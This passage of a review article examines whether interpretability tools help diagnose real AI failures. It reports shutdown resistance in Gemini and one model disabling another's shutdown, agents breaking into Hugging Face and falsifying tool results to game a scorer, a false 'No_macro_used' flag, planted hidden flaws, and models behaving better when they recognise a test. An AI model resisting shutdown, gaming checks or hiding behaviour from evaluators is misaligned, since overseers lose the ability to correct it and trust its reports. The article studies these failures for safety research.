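The researchers counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, including saving work or submitting answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run in which Palisade told it to allow the shutdown.

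The idea of conflicting instructions came from Gemini's written reasoning. In the runs with advance warning, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. If this explanation is right, resistance should disappear when the instructions set a clear priority or when the shutdown comes after the task, and it did in both cases. If the model had been trying to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more.

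However, the researchers' clearer instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. It had sometimes stopped without requesting the next one, treating that as the way to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this clarification.

The same instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Rewording the prompt doesn't require access to a model's activations, so researchers can run this test on a competitor's model.

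### What rewording can't settle

Palisade found that clearer instructions helped less. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, though Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's wording also worked less well than DeepMind's when DeepMind tried it in its own environment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

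Google DeepMind concludes that this environment is too sensitive to wording to provide good evidence of self-preservation. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that its instructions would work elsewhere.

A commenter on the study objected that an explicit instruction might override the model's reasons for resisting shutdown without removing them. A model could still treat staying on as useful for finishing its task, and comply only because it gives the instruction more weight. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning concerned only the assigned task and was not evidence of a general drive to survive. The commenter considered even this task-specific reasoning a problem, because staying on is useful for almost any task.

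They largely agree about what happened in the experiment but differ over what to expect in other situations. A developer who wants a product to shut down on request can use the clearer instruction and measure the result. That measurement doesn't predict what the model will do in a conflict the instructions don't mention.

Gemini may also not have believed the shutdown was real. Without advance warning, 33% of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With advance warning, the share was 89%. Making the threat sound worse tells researchers little if the model thinks it is solving a puzzle. They could learn more by subtracting test-related directions from its activations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and checking whether resistance returned under the clear instructions.

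Later results on similar behaviour are mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. But researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, whose prompts had no such emphasis, found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. Pressure to complete a task is therefore unlikely to explain every case.

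### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' motives. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with an investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a deployed model, with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off for the test.

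The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR does not report using activations. The agents often stated their reasons, and one wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing.

Many tasks in the test were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. For the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a language model sorted the reasons they had written down:

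- 97 wanted information about the scoring software or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

Agents could have several reasons. Understanding the scoring was the main one for about 60%, although METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it was covering for other agents. The agents also falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. A search for agents manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer found none, which makes the stated motives somewhat more credible.

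The investigators could not test those motives as DeepMind had done with Gemini, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. If it had still been available, they could have run it in a sealed environment, given it solvable tasks or let it report that a task was impossible, and counted how often it still tried to find out about the scoring. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged it.

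### Unwritten reasons and scattered causes

A transcript is less useful when the model leaves its reasons out. Mythos Preview's visible text never mentioned a grader when it set its false "No_macro_used" flag, although Anthropic found references to one in its readings of the model's internals. An investigator could still learn something by changing the prompt, for example by telling the model that nobody will grade the script and counting how often the false flag appears. This won't work if the model doesn't believe the statement, or if the failure is so sensitive to wording that any change makes it disappear. In those cases, the investigator can apply interpretability tools to the original transcript.

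Training records are easiest to use when the failure involves an unusual word that can be searched for, such as "goblin". An answer that is slightly too agreeable may contain no such word. Suppose users prefer the more agreeable of two answers 52% of the time. Someone who reads 100 of these choices would probably not notice the bias, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%. With 10,000 choices, the interval narrows to between 51% and 53%, which is enough to show the bias.

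A developer can therefore find a cause spread thinly across the data without interpretability tools, but must know which quality to measure and have people or a language model judge thousands of examples. Activations may reduce that work, as they did when Xiao and Aranguri used them to rank OLMo 2's preference pairs.

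## How real cases differ from benchmark demonstrations

The cases so far differ in who could use the model, how investigators checked their diagnosis, and whether a repair reached anyone.

| Case | Model in public use? | Who noticed | Tool | Check on the result | Baseline tried | Fix adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from OLMo 2 | Yes | Researchers | Activation directions for training pairs | Retraining | Gradients; a judging model | Research copies only |
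| Llama 3.1 on 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Users | Labelled neurons | None | None | No |
| Seahorse emoji in ChatGPT | Yes | Users | Logit lens on an open model | None | None | None reported |
| Regexes in generated tests | Yes | Benchify | SAE steering | Regex counts and broader tests | Prompts, probes, contrastive vectors | No |
| Personal data at Rakuten | Yes | Known in advance | SAE classifier | Real customer messages | Probes; fine-tuned and prompted models | Yes |
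| Opus 4.6 switching languages | Early versions only | Early customers | NLA | SAE feature; faulty training data | None | Not stated |
| Opus 4.6 misreporting a tool | Probably | Automated audit | NLA | Attribution graph | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI model validating false beliefs | Not stated | Researchers | SAE attribution | Steering | Change in feature activity | None reported |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Yes | Users and staff | None | None reported | Not applicable | Yes |
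| Goblins in ChatGPT | Yes | Users and staff | None | Comparison of rewards | Not applicable | Yes |

None of these cases combines a failure that users found, a diagnosis based on the model's internals, and a fix that reached users. Rakuten's detector handles a known risk, and neither of the ChatGPT fixes relied on activations.

In nearly every case, someone knew what the bad output looked like before examining any activations. The cases differ most in their use of baselines. Researchers compared methods when they could count successes, as with regexes or missed phone numbers, but when they wanted to explain a single strange transcript, they usually tried one method and looked for supporting evidence.

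In a benchmark, researchers choose a task with a known answer, repeat it many times and compare several methods, so they can measure how often a tool works. But that task may differ from the problem an engineer needs to solve.

### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, such as a role-play. They also put alarming text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in that text, so that a classifier could not succeed using vocabulary alone.

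The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks. They then ran a harder test on 3,850 examples with two other jailbreaks, new harmless instructions and prompts from different sources. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

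A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using the single best SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the classifier fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

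This result arose partly because the SAE discarded useful information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks. An engineer who tested the SAE only on familiar data would have missed most of this loss.

The result doesn't show why the SAE lacked a good feature. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, or that it does but the SAE failed to learn it. Their team shifted effort away from SAE research, citing this result among others. They described the few successes against proper baselines as mostly niche or contrived. They gave the regex case as an example, because "is a regex" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily learn. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

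### Adding an SAE to a full toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an SAE would improve on the best of the classifiers an engineer already has. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained five kinds of standard classifier on a model's activations. For each task, they chose the classifier that scored best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the choice with SAE classifiers among the candidates.

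Under this procedure, a method that does well in validation only by luck can lower the test score. Suppose the best standard classifier has an AUC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE classifier scores 0.92 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The engineer would choose the SAE classifier for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 in test AUC. Under ordinary conditions, the procedure chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

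Ordinary conditions favour standard classifiers, so the researchers made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | How they compared methods | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAEs | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAEs | No meaningful gain |
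| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE classifier against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered test data for eight tasks | One SAE classifier against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not be used to choose a method.

The result for wrong labels differs from Goodfire's at Rakuten, perhaps because Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole texts from the activation at the last token. Their average over 113 tasks also doesn't rule out an advantage for SAEs on a particular task, but an engineer shouldn't assume poor data alone is a reason to use an SAE.

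### Steering towards a chosen concept

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe its scoring. GPT-4o rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

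An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method can't raise its score by filling an answer with references to baseball until it stops making sense.

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs and that prompting worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen partially rebutted this in May 2026, attributing much of the SAEs' poor result to bad labels. The original test used Neuronpedia's automatic labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds to sports scores, steering with it will fail even when the SAE has another feature that fits baseball better.

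They labelled the features of Gemma 2's SAEs with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject. A feature got a tag if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few other posts. They discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features.

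With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A company deciding how to fix a product would make that comparison anyway.

Keeping only the best 50 matches makes the task easier than debugging, because it favours concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, while an engineer has to work on whatever concept is causing the failure. AxBench also rewards adding a concept, whereas Benchify wanted to remove one and had already tried prompting.

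### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features when those features are already known. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and average number of active features.

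In the more realistic version, some features occurred about once in 16 activations and others about once in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

An SAE can reconstruct most activations well without learning a rare concept, because missing that concept adds little to the average error. This is a particular problem for debugging, since a rare failure may depend on a rare concept. The TopK design, which the Rakuten detector and Tilde Research's SAEs for Llama both use, did best in the test on artificial features. But those features occur independently, so they are a poor guide to the exact percentage in a language model.

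In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B but kept parts of each SAE at or near random values. In the version that performed best, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
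| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Despite its name, the baseline is only partly random, because training could turn its directions by up to 37 degrees and the encoder could learn when each feature should be active. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore helps, but a small part of that training is enough for high scores.

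Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It is another reason to treat a feature's label as a hypothesis when debugging.

### Known concepts and unknown causes

All the tests on real models start with a concept that a person has chosen. In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's result, one participant argued that this gives linear probes an unfair advantage, because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a chosen concept when the data is clean. The language model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE could capture that concept accurately while scoring badly on the human version. The participant suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request.

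A similar reply is that SAEs are for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Discovery fits debugging better than classification does. For example, nobody knew to train a probe for badly translated prompts before investigating why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian.

Smith and colleagues made a discovery of this kind in their own study. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison. This helped the linear probes too, so the final scores understate the SAE's contribution.

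However, tools used for discovery also need to be compared with a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary linear probe was most active. Marks listed other tasks where a simple method worked well. In one, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

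Marks concludes from results like these that the SAE's success was less impressive than it had seemed, and that tasks where any kind of interpretability has an advantage are rarer than he had thought. He still puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know about a problem but can't collect data that isolates it, as he had argued about the regex repair. To test this use, he would let people read the features' labels and exclude irrelevant features, a step that none of the automatic SAE classifiers above included.

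Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this, using a language model instead of a person to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. On two tasks, using only the top-ranked feature improved the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. This suggests labels can help a classifier generalise, although the study covered only three tasks.

### Investigators with a hidden flaw to find

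Auditing games test discovery more directly. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and give it to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others at Anthropic had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason.

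The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In an earlier version of the game, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents about the Oxford study and failed with one trained without them. The successful agents may therefore have been using the SAE as a complicated way to search those documents.

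Ordinary search was a strong baseline here too. When agents could search the text from the model's initial training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. NLAs gave them no further advantage. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they assumed the problem had started there and spent most of their time on that data.

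The NLA benefited somewhat from earlier research on the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the middle, where others had already found features related to reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An engineer investigating a new failure wouldn't know which layer to choose.

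If a company ran the agent many times to make up for its 13% success rate, it would still have to work out which reports were correct. Ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but typically eight or nine would be wrong, and the company would have no answer key. It could test each proposed cause, as the Opus 4.6 researchers did when they looked for faulty training data, but every test takes time.

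### Tools that work alone but don't help an agent

A test with only one planted flaw may favour a particular tool, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models with 14 different planted flaws among them, including flattery, bias against AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

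| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling, which lets the agent write the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a second model writing many varied attempts | 51.6% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing many varied attempts | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a second model in this way, and none of them needed access to activations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, did better but did not match the best prompting tools.

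SAEs did clearly help in one case. With chat alone, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it then found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. However, activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the prompting tools each raised it to 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent using it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. Another was that some tools distracted the agents. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those.

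Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The agents had a useful clue, an SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

This gap matters because companies would increasingly use agents for such work. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. People might also use the same evidence better than agents do, which AuditBench doesn't measure.

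### What planting a flaw changes

A planted flaw can be unrealistically easy to find. Some AuditBench models learned their flaws from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and others from example conversations. When a document-trained model continues raw text, it may reproduce part of a document that describes its flaw. Agents using the second-model version of text completion identified the flaw in over 80% of runs on these models. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in the activations, as it does with other planted failures.

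Researchers can also make the flaw unrealistically hard to find. AuditBench trained every model to avoid confessing its flaw. The easier models learned this from conversations with the confessions edited out. For the harder models, training also marked the original confessions as bad answers. Agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easier models that had learned their flaw from documents, but only 22.2% of the time on the harder models that had learned it from conversations. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

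Most of the failures in the table above involved no concealment of this kind. The test generator's regexes and Opus 4.6's Russian answers were both plainly visible. An engineer normally starts with a bad answer, and the harder task is to explain it, because it may have several causes. An AuditBench agent has to find a symptom first, but then only has to name the behaviour.

Benchmarks also score findings differently from how a developer would judge them. Llama 3.3, the model Sheshadri and colleagues modified, had oddities of its own that the researchers did not remove. An agent that reported one of these would fail the benchmark, even if the oddity was a real problem that a developer would want to know about.

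### Bias that returned with realistic detail

Benchmarks can also make a simple fix look better than it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studies models that decide which job applicants to interview. In earlier tests that changed only the name on a résumé, telling the model not to discriminate nearly eliminated racial and gender bias.

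Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from a public careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed fair now consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men when the applicants were otherwise identical, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were all deployed at the time, and several open-weight models.

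Nobody had planted this bias, and reading the models' reasoning did not reveal it, because the models justified their decisions in neutral terms. Removing names from the résumés would not be enough to prevent it, because the models also responded to college affiliations. In one test, the researchers changed only whether an applicant belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black university or a mostly white one.

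They then edited the activations of the open-weight models. For race, they took the average activation r₁ on prompts about one group and r₂ on prompts about the other. They divided the difference between the averages by the spread of each number and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. The target value b is the midpoint between the groups:

b = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) / 2

For each new activation v, the edit moves the component along u to that midpoint:

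v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the group averages are 4 and 2, then b is 3. Activations with values of 4.5 and 1.8 along u both move to 3. Later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. Setting the value to zero would also remove the difference, but it would shift every activation much further. In early trials, zeroing damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

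The directions came from simple synthetic prompts, but the edit worked on real résumés too. It reduced the gap to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them, including those where the models inferred race from a college. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral but by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3.

This is a stronger case for an internal repair than the regex study. The prompt baseline failed under realistic conditions, and no simple filter can reject a biased decision, because each decision looks reasonable by itself. But the method uses a difference between two averages, so the case supports editing activations in general, not SAEs in particular. The method also needs a known problem and labelled examples. Karvonen and Marks simulated the hiring process, so their result doesn't show how biased any employer's system was or that an employer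 adopted the repair.

### When a model recognises the test

Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the transcript poor evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic reports that NLA readings suggested evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

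To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and generated an NLA description for each token. A language model then graded the descriptions, and they flagged a transcript if the grader judged that at least one description referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

This rule makes the percentage hard to interpret. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the chance of at least one mention among 50 would be:

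1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 26%

The researchers therefore warn against reading 26% as the model's degree of belief. The comparison with ordinary use is more informative, because the same rule flagged very few transcripts from ordinary use. Some descriptions of SWE-bench problems also named the benchmark's format, so the model may have recognised a familiar type of task without suspecting that anyone was checking its behaviour.

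Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure by steering the model's representations of being tested. Steering towards them raised the number of flagged transcripts, and steering away from them lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though some of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

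The method can also miss awareness that the model states in its written response. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. These remarks were a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss them.

These percentages don't show that awareness changed the model's behaviour. The steering experiments on Mythos Preview are better evidence of such an effect, because misbehaviour increased moderately when researchers subtracted test-related directions. An engineer trying to reproduce a customer's problem should therefore keep as much of the original conversation as possible, instead of writing a short test prompt on the same subject. A bare résumé with a warning about discrimination looks rather like a fairness test, which might partly explain why realistic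 details changed the hiring results.

### The investigations nobody publishes

Published cases probably make interpretability tools look more useful than they are. Suppose 20 teams each use the tools to investigate a model's failure, and two find a convincing explanation. If only those two publish, readers won't see the 18 investigations in which the tools didn't help.

Many of the published investigations come from organisations such as Goodfire, Transluce and Anthropic, which have a reason to show that their tools work. Their results can still be correct, but these organisations have little reason to write up an investigation in which researchers read thousands of features and learned nothing.

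Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the field and found three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each examining a single example in detail. They knew of only two studies that had found SAEs unhelpful. Smith and colleagues published their own negative result as informal notes because they didn't think it would make a good paper.

Benchmarks also have a selection problem, because researchers can only score problems whose answers they know. A failure that a team investigates but never explains will not appear in a benchmark and will rarely appear as a case study. AuditBench reports both successful and unsuccessful runs, but only for flaws that researchers planted. For failures that nobody planted, a developer could publish a list of every investigation its interpretability team began in a given period, including the ones it abandoned.

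## Practical tasks that would test usefulness

To find out whether engineers could have diagnosed a problem without interpretability tools, researchers have to try several methods on the same problem and compare the results. A complete list of a team's investigations would show how often the tools led to a diagnosis, but not whether the same engineers could have found the cause without them.

### What a fair task requires

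A fair task starts with a failure that arose naturally, since a planted flaw can be unrealistically easy or hard to detect. The measure of success must not depend on the tool being tested. If one sparse autoencoder feature points to a cause, a second feature from the same autoencoder that points to the same cause adds little evidence. A drop in bad answers after retraining to remove that cause is independent evidence.

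Expert opinion is not a reliable substitute for such tests. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares hypotheses about how a language model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a strategy board game. Three developers who had worked on the training gave the highest average helpfulness rating, 0.90 out of 1, to hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the games. But only 3 of these 14 hypotheses significantly helped other language models tell early games from late ones. Hypotheses based on groups of related SAE features were rated slightly lower, at 0.85, but 26 of 29 helped.

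Baselines need as much tuning as the new tool. Suppose random variation in a score has a standard deviation of one percentage point. A researcher who tries 20 equally good settings of one method and reports the best score gains, on average, about 1.9 points by luck over someone who tries one setting of another. Organisers can prevent this by allowing the same amount of tuning for every method and having researchers choose settings on prompts that don't count towards the final score.

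The score should also include side effects and the total time and money spent, including on setting up the tool. Organisers should register each attempt before it begins, so that they have to report failures.

### Starting from a goal or from a mechanism

Researchers disagree about how to choose their tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks by December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends starting from a concrete goal. The researcher then picks a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team advises trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

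This advice comes partly from the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. But nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a lower error would let an engineer do. The team learned more by testing predictions. For example, its SAE classifiers unexpectedly did worse than probes on new jailbreaks.

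In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's change of strategy, Nanda (2025) argues that simple steering can work better than more complex methods. The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on the existing tests because the model recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself could have caused the bad behaviour if the direction also contained something related to misalignment. Nanda's team considers this unlikely here but thinks researchers should check for it.

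*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. It compares testing a model from outside to debugging with print statements, each of which gives a little information that may be misleading. A proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. The essay also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, like a program repaired by changing settings until the error went away.

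It cites progress on small parts of models. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Newer explanations of similar behaviours need only about six neurons and attention channels. However, they come from models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the method can't yet explain a failure in an existing product. One reader also objected that a complete explanation is out of reach, because an engineer would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

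*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing methods with simpler baselines on proxy tasks favours work that improves a score over work that increases understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of understanding that led to better models, including a 2013 attribution method that its inventors used to design a leading image classifier. But these examples involve improving model design rather than repairing a model already in use.

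One debugging test that could satisfy both sides is whether an engineer who understands a mechanism can predict failures on prompts nobody has tried, and perhaps in the next version of the model. If understanding the mechanism is as valuable as its defenders expect, the engineer should be able to do this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts successful prediction of this kind as a proxy task. A poor result would count against the current tool, though a later tool might still succeed.

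### Five tasks

Sharkey and colleagues, whose survey of open problems appeared in a journal in September 2025, include better monitoring and better control of AI systems among the field's goals. Nobody can score goals this broad without first deciding what investigators receive and what they must produce. The table does this for five debugging tasks:

| Task | Input | Output | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
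| Trace a behaviour to training examples | Bad answers, training data, and checkpoints from before and after training | A ranked list of examples | Fall in bad answers after removing the top examples and retraining | Text search; a judging model; gradients |
| Predict which new prompts will fail | The model and some known failures | A failure rate for each of 200 new prompts | Squared error against the measured rates | A language model that reads only the known failures |
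| Repair one behaviour | The model, some known failures and a limit on damage | A changed model, prompt or filter | Failures that remain, for repairs within the limit | A better prompt; resampling; fine-tuning on good answers |
| Find unannounced changes between releases | Both versions, without release notes | Ten claimed changes | Claims that hold on new prompts | A language model that compares the versions' answers |
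| Explain a failed training run | Transcripts, rewards and checkpoints | One cause and one correction | Success of corrected reruns against unchanged ones | Counts of tool calls; summaries of transcripts |

### Tracing harmful answers in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri's OLMo 2 study, published by Goodfire, is the closest existing trial of the tracing task. It examines a failure found in the model, includes two serious baselines and bases its score on retraining. Its details show how hard it is to make such a comparison fair.

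Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, then added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 prompts on which OLMo 2 gave harmful answers only after preference training and only with the added instruction. Averaging the changes in activations over these prompts gave them a direction for ranking the preference pairs. To score each retrained model, they sampled 100 answers to each of 120 other prompts, taken from real users.

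The activation method beat both baselines, the gradient method and the judging model, when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but it did worse than both when they removed the smallest number of pairs they tried. A developer who wanted to discard as little data as possible might therefore choose one of the baselines.

The activation method also had a small advantage in tuning, because the researchers chose its layer using the same 120 prompts they used for the final score. They steered the earlier checkpoint at several layers and picked layer 20, where harmful answers increased most.

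The $30 cost of ranking doesn't include building the direction. For each of the 8,000 requests, the researchers generated 100 answers with the instruction and 100 without it from each checkpoint, then had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. Scoring them would cost about $2,100 at the judging baseline's price per answer. The gradient method relied on the same 150 prompts, but the judging baseline didn't need them. A company that already had failing prompts from its customers could avoid most of this expense.

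Side effects were small. Removing pairs did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the accepted and rejected answers slightly lowered mathematics scores. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests a little more often. A possible reason is that removing pairs that favour compliance gives more influence to pairs that favour refusing harmless requests. One of the lowest-ranked pairs, for example, marks a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme as the better answer.

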